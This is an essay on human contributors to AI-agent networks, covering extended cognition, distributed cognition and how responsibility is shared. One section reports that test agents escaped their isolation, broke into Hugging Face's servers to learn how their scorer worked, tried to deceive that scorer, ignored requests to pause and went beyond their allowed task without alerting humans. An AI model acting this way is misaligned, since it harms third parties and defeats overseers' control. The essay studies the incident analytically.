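# Humans in AI-Agent Networks: Collective Cognition and Responsibility

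## People, agents and the claim of a larger intelligence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, without a person directing each step. An agent network links several agents and the people around them so that the output of one affects what others do. The people write the software, connect it to databases and suppliers, set it tasks and approve its actions. Some researchers hold that people who do this work contribute to an intelligence larger than any person or machine in the network. The claim matters outside the philosophy of mind because agent networks can do harm that nobody in them intended, and a hospital, a company or a court then has to decide who is responsible.

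### How an agent network fits together

Most agents have a language model at their core, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Because the model can only produce text, an agent builder surrounds it with software that supplies a goal, passes the model's requests to other programs, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the task ends or the budget runs out. These other programs, such as a web search, a calculator or an order form, are the agent's tools. A tool connection is the link through which the model can look up what a tool does and use it. Common standards have made these connections easy to add. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points to two: the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, through which agents pass work to one another. With these standards, an agent can use skills that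 its builder did not program.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of agents preparing a financial report. One agent coordinates, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The coordinator then writes up the result. These agents hand work to each other on purpose, but agents can also affect one another without communicating, through something they all watch.

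Ana, a programmer, publishes a tool that looks up a medical distributor's stock and recent orders. Ben builds a purchasing agent for hospitals that uses Ana's tool. Chen deploys the agent at one hospital, where Dana approves its orders. Nine other hospitals also use Ben's agent. Suppose each of the ten needs 100 boxes of gloves a week, and the distributor receives 1,000 boxes a week and keeps 500 in reserve. One week, one of the other hospitals has a busy ward and orders 200 boxes, so the reserve falls to 400. The agents at the remaining nine, including Dana's, read the extra order as a sign of a coming shortage, and the next week each orders 200 to be safe. Orders now total 1,900 boxes, but the distributor has only 1,400. This creates a real shortage, although nurses are using gloves at nearly the usual rate. Dana saw only her own hospital's order, which was for a sensible quantity and gave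 a true reason.

The shortage is an emergent outcome because it came from the interaction of the parts, and no single part aimed at it or would have produced it alone. More people than these four contributed to it. Anyone whose work goes into a network is a contributor, and contributors take part in several ways.

| Role | What the person does | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The company whose model runs Ben's agent |
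| Agent builder | Turns the model into an agent for some purpose | Ben |
| Tool author | Writes a tool that agents can use | Ana |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work in an organisation | Chen |
| User | Sets the agent a task | A ward manager who asks for gloves |
| Approver | Accepts or refuses the agent's proposed actions | Dana |
| Hired worker | Does a narrow job that the agent cannot do | A clerk who counts boxes for the agent |

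### The claim of a larger intelligence

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) makes a bold recent version of the claim that people and AI agents can together form a larger intelligence. It rejects the older idea of a single machine mind that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity, and argues that intelligence has never belonged to individuals alone. In its account, primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, and language let each generation start from what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved shared knowledge into institutions that coordinate over longer spans than any of their members. The paper argues that each step created a new and larger unit of thinking, and that societies of people and AI agents are the next.

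Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy as a whole. They conclude that "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was". The modern counterpart is the "centaur", their word for a composite actor that is part human and part machine. It may be one person directing many agents, one AI system serving many people, or many of both in shifting combinations, and a person may join and leave several in a day. They add that corporations and states already act in ways that no member fully controls, and that agents could extend that pattern to billions of minds. On this view, Dana, like the scribe, works within a system without understanding what it does as a whole.

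Evans and colleagues published the short essay in *Science*. Its experimental support comes from their own study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They found that such models produce something like a debate among several viewpoints, and that this debate accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Because the debate takes place inside a single model, the study is evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it falls well short of showing that ten hospitals full of agents and clerks reason together.

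The scribe is then the only remaining example that supports the case for networks. The first claim, that he did not grasp the whole system, is easy to accept. The second, that the system was "functionally" more intelligent than he was, depends on a standard of intelligence that the word "functionally" does not specify. If doing something he could not do is enough, then a clay tablet was also more intelligent than he was, since it held more figures than he could remember.

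The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research, whose talk is the subject of Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, takes a similar view. Weyl argues that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligences because they have abilities that people lack on their own, and that AI is another way of extending them. Weyl does offer a standard, which gives more weight to whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic than to whether it completes a task as a human would. The hospital network would do badly by this standard because nothing in it detects that its own orders are causing the shortage.

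Tomašev and colleagues make a claim that is more cautious and easier to test. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform, and most safety research assumes that it will arrive as one machine. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general ability may first appear across a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Agents differ in their tools, training and surrounding software, so each is good at some things and poor at others. If they can find one another and pass work along, the group can handle a wider range of tasks than any member. Cost also favors such groups, since a cheap specialist is often good enough for tasks where the best general model is too expensive. Evidence for the hypothesis would be a network that routinely solves problems, across a wide range of fields, that none of its agents can solve alone.

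Such a group might work like a firm, with goals and beliefs distinct from those of its members, or like a financial market, where prices combine the knowledge of thousands of traders without any need to assume that the market has aims. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both. They expect people mostly to orchestrate the agents and check the results, but they also consider a network that sets its own objectives and assigns narrow jobs to human experts or to anyone who can do manual work. They admit that human help could make the hypothesis trivial, because a group that includes a capable person can already do what a person can. They answer that the network still counts, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents alone set the objectives.

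They are writing about future networks, whereas Evans and colleagues think the intelligence explosion has in a real sense begun. There is good reason for the caution. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) traces the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and specialisation. It observes that today's AI collectives often gain from running many agents at once, but that their agents specialise only superficially. It leaves open whether a group of near-identical models can become cleverer than its members. The experiments in *Superminds Test* (2026) found no spontaneous collective intelligence on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

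### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test formed a network that nobody had planned. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its servers and took some private data and code. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

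The agents' apparent motive was to learn how their test was scored. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the proof without the break-in, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. METR had AI software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main reason for joining, though METR had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the proof was obtained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores. Greenblatt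 (2026), one of the three outside investigators, adds in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to deceive the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents divided the labour. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the rest. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have. It also warns that the AI agents it used to read most of the transcripts may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. OpenAI calls the swarm "not a perfectly coherent intelligence": agents got in the way of one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

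No person ordered or approved the attack, but OpenAI's staff had chosen the test, started the runs and left off safeguards that the company's public products carry, in order to measure the models' full ability. The monitors that read agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests. An internal team had seen a warning sign in late May, when an agent used an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led on-call staff to agents doing the same in an earlier run of this test, and the staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, the company rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. No agent reported the attack, and METR found at most six cases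 in about 1,300 transcripts in which an agent even considered alerting a human.

In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety-testing company Apollo Research, stressed that no human was in the loop, nobody intended the attack and the harm was real. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that the agent had not gone rogue, because such systems are meant to break into servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness.

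METR's evidence counts against Newport's view of the agents. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and before joining the attack on Hugging Face, many of them wrote that it was outside their task. The charge of sloppiness is better supported, given what the on-call staff knew on 27 June. It is also compatible with Hobbhahn's point, because people took no part in the attack itself, though their decisions made it possible.

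### Four things the claim can mean

To say that people contribute to a larger intelligence is to say at least one of the following, and writers often slide between them:

1. Contributors help cause what the network does.
2. They are parts of a cognitive system, a set of parts that together remember, infer, plan or solve problems.
3. They are members of a group agent, a group that has goals and beliefs of its own and acts on them, as people often say of a company or a court.
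4. Their own responsibility changes as a result.

Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana all helped to cause the glove shortage, but so did the power company that kept the hospitals' computers running, and nobody would call the power company part of anyone's thinking. Being part of a cognitive system must therefore require more than helping to cause the result. What else it requires is disputed, and the example of the scribe does not settle the question.

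A cognitive system also does not have to be a group agent. The traders in a market may jointly work out a price without forming a group that has goals of its own. The hospital network looks similar. Each of its ten agents has the goal of keeping one hospital supplied, but the ten together have no goal, and certainly not the goal of causing a shortage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to a group with aims, since they shared a project and gave one another orders. Yet the people who launched them did not share the project or know about it. If those agents did form a group agent, it is hard to see how OpenAI's staff could have been members of it, though it would not have existed without them. A network might therefore contain a group mind that does not include the humans around it.

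The last reading needs its own argument, because it could support opposite conclusions about Dana's responsibility. She might be responsible for less, because the shortage arose where she could not see it, or for more, because she contributed her judgement to a system that did harm. Neither conclusion follows merely from the fact that she was a cause, a part or a member.

### Four senses of responsibility

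Part of the difficulty is that the word "responsibility" has several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter et al., 2023) treats responsibility as a relation between an actor and an occurrence. It distinguishes role, causal, legal and moral senses, building on a classic scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means that someone or something helped bring about an outcome. Dana and Ana's tool are both causally responsible for the shortage. Moral responsibility means being open to justified blame or praise, and it usually requires control and knowledge. Dana had some control because she could refuse the order, but she lacked knowledge because her screen showed only one of the ten hospitals. *What's my role?* (2024) sets out the usual view for AI in safety-critical systems, which is that a person must have helped cause a harm to be morally responsible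 for it, but that helping to cause it is not enough.

Accountability is a duty to explain an outcome and to face its consequences, whether or not one is to blame. Chen is accountable when the hospital's board asks why the gloves ran out, even before anyone knows whether Chen did something wrong. A person can also be accountable for an outcome they did not cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a captain, who answers for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, who answers for a child's behaviour. The paper classes these as forms of moral responsibility that do not always involve causation, but accountability seems the better name, because the ship's owner can demand an explanation from the captain without thinking worse of her.

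Usage varies on this point. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) presents it, explains moral responsibility in terms of who is accountable or answerable, which merges the two ideas. The declaration separately lists role responsibility, which concerns whose duty it was to do something. That idea is worth keeping alongside the others because it explains why Dana's failure to query an order counts for more than the same failure by a passing nurse.

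Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it may or may not depend on fault. A legal system could make Ben's company pay for a defective agent although nobody there was careless, and impose no liability on Ana although she was careless.

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything. If they are right, blame for what agents do must fall on a person or an organisation. Otherwise there is a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for being blamed.

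The different senses of responsibility did not all apply to the same parties after the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents and the staff who launched them all helped to cause it. OpenAI gave a public account of its part and paused some of its training, but that account cannot settle whether it is legally liable. Moral blame is harder to assign. The on-call staff who let the June run continue had the control that blame requires, but they did not know what agents in another run would do two weeks later.

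## What makes a person part of a cognitive system

Something can help cause a glove order without being part of the thinking behind it, as the power company does. Philosophers have mostly tried to distinguish causing a thought from being part of it in the simpler case of one person and one tool. Their tests can also be tried on people in a network.

### Otto's notebook

Extended cognition is the view that things outside the skull can be parts of one individual's thinking. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) defends this view by comparing three people who must judge whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets. One turns the shapes in imagination. Another can press a button that turns them on the screen. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that turns them as fast as the button does. Turning a shape in imagination is plainly cognitive, and the implant's work seems cognitive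 too. But the button does the same job as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the head.

People already use a button to rotate shapes in Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Clark and Chalmers cite research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, which found that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often turned a shape to find out whether it would fit, before they had decided where to put it.

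The argument runs as follows:

1. What makes a process cognitive is the job it does, wherever it happens.
2. So if something in the world does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it went on in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. Clark and Chalmers's version of this premise has become known as the parity principle.
3. Some things in the world do such jobs, as the button does when a player uses it to see whether a shape fits.
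4. Therefore some thinking takes place partly outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs can also lie partly outside the body. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto wants to visit it too, looks up the address in his notebook and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook entry explains his walk in the same way that her memory explains hers. If a double of Otto, identical to him inside the skin, had written "51st Street" by mistake, the double would walk to 51st Street. On their view, the two men would have different beliefs because their notebooks differed.

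Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his cognitive system because of how he uses it. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and believes it as soon as he reads it. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, but they are less sure that this is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. They allow for brief separations from the notebook, because Inga does not lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. They also allow that another person could play the notebook's role. For example, a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes might hold some of that customer's beliefs about food.

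### The crew that finds the ship

In each of these cases, one person does the thinking and everything else serves that person. Distributed cognition drops this assumption. On this view, a system of people and artefacts can carry out a cognitive task, and researchers do best to study the task at the level of the whole system. The anthropologist Hutchins (1995) developed this view in *Cognition in the Wild* by studying crews on the bridges of US Navy ships.

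One person can track a ship's position for most of a voyage, but near a port the work takes a team, which Seifert and Hutchins describe in *Learning from Error*. Bearing observers look at landmarks through telescopic sights and report each landmark's direction as a three-digit number to a plotter, who draws it as a line on the chart. Two lines would be enough to give a position, but the team always uses three, which cross to form a small triangle. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle grows, and the plotter can see that there is an error.

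No single person in this procedure works out where the ship is. An observer can do the job without thinking about direction, and the plotter depends on numbers other people have read. Hutchins therefore treats the whole navigation team as the system that computes the position, and follows the information from a sight to a spoken number to a line on the chart.

The bearing observer plays much the same role as the Sumerian scribe whom Evans and colleagues describe as a small part of a larger intelligence. Hutchins, however, studies a task with a right answer and can trace what each person adds to it. Seifert and Hutchins found that the teams made surprisingly many errors but caught nearly all of them before they affected the result. This is partly because the Navy starts sailors in the simplest jobs and then moves them to jobs that use the results, so a plotter has already worked as an observer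 and knows how bearings go wrong.

Hutchins concludes that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from their members' properties alone. The evidence supports him for teams like these, whose tools and procedures people have improved over a long time. It gives no reason to expect that exchanging information is enough to make a group do well. In Hutchins's own computer simulations of groups, more communication did not always help.

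Hutchins and Clark still disagree about what belongs at the centre of a cognitive system. Clark holds that cognition can spread beyond the body but remains organised around a living organism, usually a person. Hutchins objects that this gives too much importance to the brain. The disagreement matters for agent networks because, if every cognitive system needs a person at its centre, Dana's agent could be part of Dana's thinking, but Dana could not be part of the agent's.

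### People as parts of a machine's thinking

In *Human-Extended Machine Cognition*, Paul Smart argues that if a device can be part of the system that carries out a person's thinking, then a person can in principle be part of the system that carries out a device's. He requires that the process be one we would accept as cognitive, that people and machines carry it out together, and that the machine do most of the controlling. Without the last condition, people might simply be using a machine to think.

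To show that people can share in such a process, Smart uses Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sort pictures of galaxies by shape. If image-recognition software took over the sorting, everyone would agree that the software was part of the system that sorts galaxies. The volunteers do the same job, so it is hard to deny that they are part of the system too.

The control condition needs a different example, so Smart uses a program by Steve Branson and colleagues that identifies the bird in a photograph. Few people can recognise an indigo bunting, but almost anyone can see whether a bird has a blue belly. The program was poor at judging features such as bellies and beaks but good at calculating which question to ask next. A question about the belly will halve the list of remaining species if half of them have blue bellies, while a question about the beak is useless if they all have cone-shaped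 beaks. The program puts the best question to a person, combines the answer with its own analysis of the picture, and then chooses the next question. It does this only when the picture is too difficult to identify without human help.

In Branson's system, people supply perception, and the program decides whether to ask for it. This is good evidence that people can be working parts of a process that a machine directs, but weaker evidence that the thinking belongs to the machine. The program controls each step, but Branson's team chose the goal and wrote the rule for picking questions, so one could also say that the team was using a program and some volunteers to identify birds. Smart concedes that control is perhaps the hardest condition for his thesis to meet.

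RentAHuman, an online market that opened in February 2026, was built for AI agents to hire people. Its site, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests jobs such as collecting a package, inspecting a storefront or choosing between designs. Collecting a package is physical work, so it would not make the worker part of a cognitive system. But if an agent decides what it needs to know, sends someone to inspect a storefront and uses the report to choose its next step, that person is doing what Branson's volunteers did, and the arrangement meets Smart's conditions.

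Establishing that this happens is much harder. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 posts in February and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software. But people can use those channels too, and all 99 posts were labeled "human". *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 task listings collected at the end of May. Of these, 72 had a label linking the task to an agent or bot, and 676 had a human label. YeckehZaare warns that the labels come from users or the platforms and cannot show who designed or supervised a task. The 72 listings also came from only 20 displayed names.

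The kind of work also matters. Nearly half of the 779 listings, and three-quarters of those with an agent or bot label, required some action in the physical world. That category includes both the package and storefront tasks, so it doesn't show how many workers supplied information and how many supplied only physical labor. RentAHuman lets a person become part of an agent's thinking, but Branson's bird program is the better-documented example.

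### Being connected and being a part

The best-known objection to all of these views comes from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa. They accuse defenders of extended cognition of confusing coupling with constitution, by inferring that something is part of a thinking process from its causal connection to that process. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician.

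Clark replies that nobody said the pencil thinks. A single brain cell does not think either, but it is part of something that does. For Clark, the relevant questions are whether the whole system thinks and what the part does in it. This answers the joke, and the parity principle never relied on connection alone, since it depends on what the external thing does. But Clark still has to say which functions are cognitive, and there is no agreed answer. Smart reports that Clark suggests cognitive processes may simply be whatever processes support intelligent behaviour, a definition vague enough to include a good deal.

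On Adams and Aizawa's stricter view, cognition involves states with "nonderived content", which represent something without anyone having to assign them a meaning. The ink in Otto's notebook stands for an address only because people have agreed what letters and numbers mean, whereas on this view the states of his brain need no such agreement.

Smart notes that this requirement is less of a threat when the external parts are people. A volunteer looking at a bird has a brain, and so has whatever Adams and Aizawa think brains have. By their standard, a person is a better candidate than a notebook for being part of a cognitive system. They could still answer that all the thinking here happens in the volunteer's head and that the machine only receives the result.

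That answer is convincing for a single question about a blue belly. It is less convincing for identifying the bird, which perhaps neither the volunteer nor the program could have done alone, and for finding the ship's position, which the crew works out from information that different people hold. The case that a system of people does some thinking of its own is therefore strongest when the task is larger than anything one member does.

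### Where the system stops

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then his telephone directory, his library and the whole Internet might be too. Critics call this expansion of the mind cognitive bloat, and Smart (2017) lists "network-extended cognitive bloat" among the concerns that the Internet raises. Clark and Chalmers have a partial defence, since they expect the Internet to fail their conditions for anyone who is not unusually dependent on computers and unusually trusting. Most people do not consult it constantly or believe whatever they find there.

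By 2026 that exception covers many more people than it did in 1998. Past acceptance would still exclude most of the Internet, because nobody has already accepted everything a search might return. But Clark and Chalmers have doubts about this condition. Without it, a person who trusts a search engine completely might already believe millions of things they have never heard of. Keeping it means that an agent's new advice can never be among its user's beliefs before the user has read it.

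Networks make the problem worse. Dana's agent reads Ana's tool, which reads the distributor's records, which depend on orders from nine other hospitals. If contributing information were enough to make someone part of a cognitive system, a nurse who opened a box of gloves in another city would be part of the thinking at Dana's hospital. Under Clark's later version of the parity principle, which Wheeler quotes, a thing is part of the process "for that time", which limits how long the nurse would count but does not exclude the nurse.

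The philosopher Robert Rupert proposes a firmer limit, under which a mechanism counts as cognitive only if it belongs to a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that work together on many different tasks. A person's memory, vision and attention form such a set because they act together when the person cooks, talks or works. A calculator that someone borrows for one sum is not part of the set, because the person uses it only briefly and for a single task. Rupert also points out that human memory has quirks that a notebook lacks. For example, someone who has learned to pair one name with another finds it harder to pair the first name with a new one, because the old pair interferes. If scientists counted notebooks as memory, they would lose sight of such patterns.

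Clark answers that a creature could have a memory without this interference. That seems right about memory in general, though Rupert may be right about what psychologists should study. The demand for lasting integration is more convincing, and Clark and Chalmers partly accept it when they require that Otto's notebook be reliably available.

Rupert's requirement would exclude a worker whom an agent hires once to look at a shop window. It could include the ship's crew even though individual sailors leave, at least if roles can belong to the lasting set. Seifert and Hutchins describe a team that trains its own replacements while it works, so the roles, instruments and procedures stay in place. Dana's job could be a lasting part of the hospital's ordering in the same way, if the hospital would appoint someone else when she left.

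### Degrees and a two-way test

Being part of a cognitive system may be a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats distributed cognition this way, and draws on philosophers who stress that a tool can complement the brain without copying what the brain does. Richard Heersmink has set out dimensions along which the degree might vary. They include how much information passes between person and tool and in which directions, how reliable and lasting the connection is, and how far the person trusts what the tool provides. They also include how easily the person can use and understand the tool, how closely the two have adapted to each other, and how far the tool has changed what the person can do.

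On these dimensions, Otto and his notebook are closely integrated, while a tourist and a borrowed map are not. This approach describes real cases better than a yes-or-no answer does. But it only measures how close a connection is, and Adams and Aizawa could reply that even a very close connection to a cognitive system doesn't make something part of it.

The mutual manipulability test, from the philosophy of science, comes closer to answering them. Carl Craver proposed it for deciding which things are components of a mechanism, and David Kaplan applied it to extended cognition. Under this test, there is good reason to call a part a component if changing the part changes how the whole performs its task, and changing how the whole performs its task changes what the part does. The Tetris button passes because players who lose it become slower, and players who face harder shapes may press it more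 often.

The power company shows why the test needs care. Cutting the power stops the hospital's agent, and a longer calculation uses slightly more electricity, so each affects the other. Craver answers that background conditions have only crude effects. Power can stop an order or let it go ahead, but no small adjustment to the supply will change an order from 200 boxes to 100, which is the kind of difference a genuine part can make.

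### Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana

The test has to be applied to a particular task. The ten hospitals shared no task, but each had to decide how many boxes to order. We would call that decision cognitive if a buyer made it alone, so the question is who takes part in making it at Dana's hospital.

| Person | Could the person change the content of this week's order? | Does this week's ordering problem change what the person does? | Verdict |
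|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who wrote the stock tool | Not through her ordinary work, because the tool runs without her | No, unless someone reports a fault while the order is waiting | Not a part, though her tool is |
| Ben, who built the agent | Only by stepping in to alter the agent | No, unless Ben is watching it work | Not a part, though the agent is |
| Chen, who deployed it | Yes, by changing a setting such as the spending limit | Only when Chen reviews the orders and adjusts the settings | A part during those reviews, otherwise not |
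| Dana, if she reads each order | Yes, because her reasons decide which quantities go through | Yes, because a strange order makes her check with the ward | A part |
| Dana, if she approves everything unread | No, she only lets orders through | No, she does the same whatever the order is | A cause, but not a part of the thinking |

Ana and Ben built components of the system, but that does not make them components themselves. If Ana retired tomorrow, her tool would return the same figures and the agent would place the same order. Her knowledge matters to the order because she put it into the tool, much as Otto earlier wrote addresses in his notebook. Many language models now look up outside documents before they answer, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) credits Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, with noticing how closely this design resembles the extended mind. However,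 the model consults the document, and its author need not be involved at the time.

The same distinction applies to some of the people who find work through RentAHuman. The company says it has handled jobs such as recording household chores to train robots. Someone who records these chores helps to build a future robot, but will not be part of its cognitive system when it does chores itself.

Hutchins gives a reason to resist this distinction. Navigators rely on charts and instruments in which earlier generations have already done part of the calculation, so he describes the computation as spread over time as well as over people. On that view, a mapmaker who died a century ago contributed to today's position, and Ana contributes to this week's order. Processes that last for centuries can be studied too, and Ana may well belong to the one by which hospitals learn to buy supplies. But deciding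 this week's order is a different process. A theory that made every past toolmaker part of every present decision would bring back cognitive bloat. People who build agents and tools therefore usually contribute to a larger intelligence by causally influencing its thinking, without being part of that thinking.

Whether Dana is part of the cognitive system depends on whether she reads the orders she approves. Suppose the agent proposes 2,000 boxes by mistake. If she reads the order, she will probably refuse it, and if someone tells her that the distributor's reserve is safe, she may refuse an order for 200 as well. In both cases, information passes through her and changes the result. If she approves everything unread, both orders go through, and the hospital's orders would be the same if it replaced her with a program that always clicks "approve". She can still hold up a purchase by going on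 holiday, but that is only the crude kind of effect that the power company has.

In a third version of the job, Dana reads every order carefully and believes whatever it tells her. The agent affects her, since she comes to think that the hospital needs 2,000 boxes, but because she never questions it, she has no effect on what it orders. She is no more a part of the hospital's decision than if she had not read the order. Yet the same trust moves the agent closer to being part of her own mind, because she consults it regularly and believes it automatically, as Otto does his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes this tension in extended cognition generally. It calls automatic endorsement the main way human-AI teams fail, and concludes that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it rather than extending their mind with it.

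Most approvers probably fall between these cases. Dana might read only the orders above 150 boxes, or read closely on Monday and hardly at all by Friday. Clark's phrase "for that time" suits her because she can be part of the decision about one order and only a cause of the decision about the next. Neither her job title nor a log that shows a click beside every order is enough to tell which she was.

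Even the careful Dana could not have prevented the glove shortage. Seifert and Hutchins write that to catch an error, a person needs access to some sign of it, enough knowledge to recognise it, and attention. They add that people in different positions notice different things. Dana had the attention and probably the knowledge, but the sign was in the orders of nine other hospitals, which she could not see. Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculation but watches how the whole team does it. The hospitals had ten approvers, each of whom could be a working part of one decision, but they had no one to watch all ten decisions together.

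## Whether a network of agents shows intelligence of its own

Dana can be a working part of one hospital's decision, but she can belong to a larger intelligence only if the network around her has one. Three signs would show that it does:

1. The network solves problems that its best member could not solve alone.
2. It holds information in different members and brings it together when a task needs it.
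3. Exchanges between members correct errors more often than they spread them.

A ship's navigation team shows all three, but the ten hospitals show none, because their agents spread a false alarm instead of correcting it.

### Abilities that depend on organisation

A group can outdo each of its members without the group itself thinking. Ten clerks count more boxes in an hour than one clerk does, but the total is just the sum of their counts. Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone, in *Recognizing group cognition* (2010), argue that some groups have abilities that depend on how their members are organised. They use a test from the philosopher William Wimsatt: a result is a mere sum if rearranging or swapping the parts doesn't change it. Swapping the clerks between storerooms doesn't change the total. But on the ship, the same sailors with the same skills could not work out the ship's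 position if the observers called their numbers to one another and never to the plotter.

Theiner and colleagues look at particular abilities, such as solving problems and remembering, so they can leave aside the unsettled question of what makes a process cognitive in general. This approach requires separate evidence for each ability, because a network that remembers well may still reason badly.

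Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that ranged from visual puzzles to negotiation. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for much of the difference between groups. This factor correlated only weakly with members' individual intelligence, and more strongly with how well they read other people's feelings, how evenly they shared the conversation, and the proportion of women in the group.

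Other psychologists disputed this. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data and found little support for a single factor, while Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran new experiments in which members' IQ explained most of the differences between groups. Riedl and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original researchers, then pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. The pooled data make the factor hard to dismiss, though how much individual ability contributes is still an open question.

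Even an undisputed factor would not establish the first of the three signs, because it ranks groups against each other. The top-ranked group might still do worse than its smartest member working alone.

### Moltbook under test

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and gave researchers a far larger group to study. As on Reddit, agents post in topical communities, comment and vote. A person sets up an agent and verifies it with an email address and a post on X. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server at intervals and follows it. Within weeks the site had more than two million registered agents. Some seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans or declaring humanity obsolete, and screenshots of these posts made headlines.

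Nobody gave the agents a joint task, so any collective intelligence would have had to arise by itself. *Superminds Test* looked for it by experiment, defining it as a group doing better than its best member acting alone. The experiment used accounts that looked like ordinary agents to post three kinds of problem.

| Problem | Posts | Posts with any comment | What the comments achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
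| Answer a very hard exam question | 2,158 | 35 | At least one correct comment on 4 posts; the discussion as a whole reached the answer on 3 |
| Solve a school maths problem from facts scattered across comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
| Continue a count, such as one, two, three | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments gave the right next number |

Two leading models of the time, working alone, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the 2,158 exam questions correctly, compared with about 0.2% for the agents on Moltbook. The comparison is uneven because the researchers required the models to answer, while the agents could ignore the questions. On the 35 questions that drew comments, the models got five and seven right, and the commenters got four. These results show no sign of a group outperforming its best member, but 35 questions are too few to measure a small difference.

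The school problems are more informative. To answer one, an agent had to combine facts that other accounts had posted separately, and nearly every agent that tried succeeded. The network did not show the second sign, mainly because agents ignored 93 of the 103 posts. Even the successes were modest, since each time a single agent read the thread and did the sum, as a person reading a noticeboard might.

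Estimates of how many Moltbook posts drew comments vary by study and period. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, covered the site up to 8 February and found comments on 81% of posts. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed it until 9 March and found comments on 40%. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, found comments on 6.5% for January to March. A surge in posts explains part of the fall. On 5 February Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours, and the share of posts that drew a comment dropped from 90% to 32%. The last two studies may differ because of how they collected data, since Lu and colleagues had more posts than Zerhoudi and colleagues but fewer than half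 as many comments.

### Social form and social function

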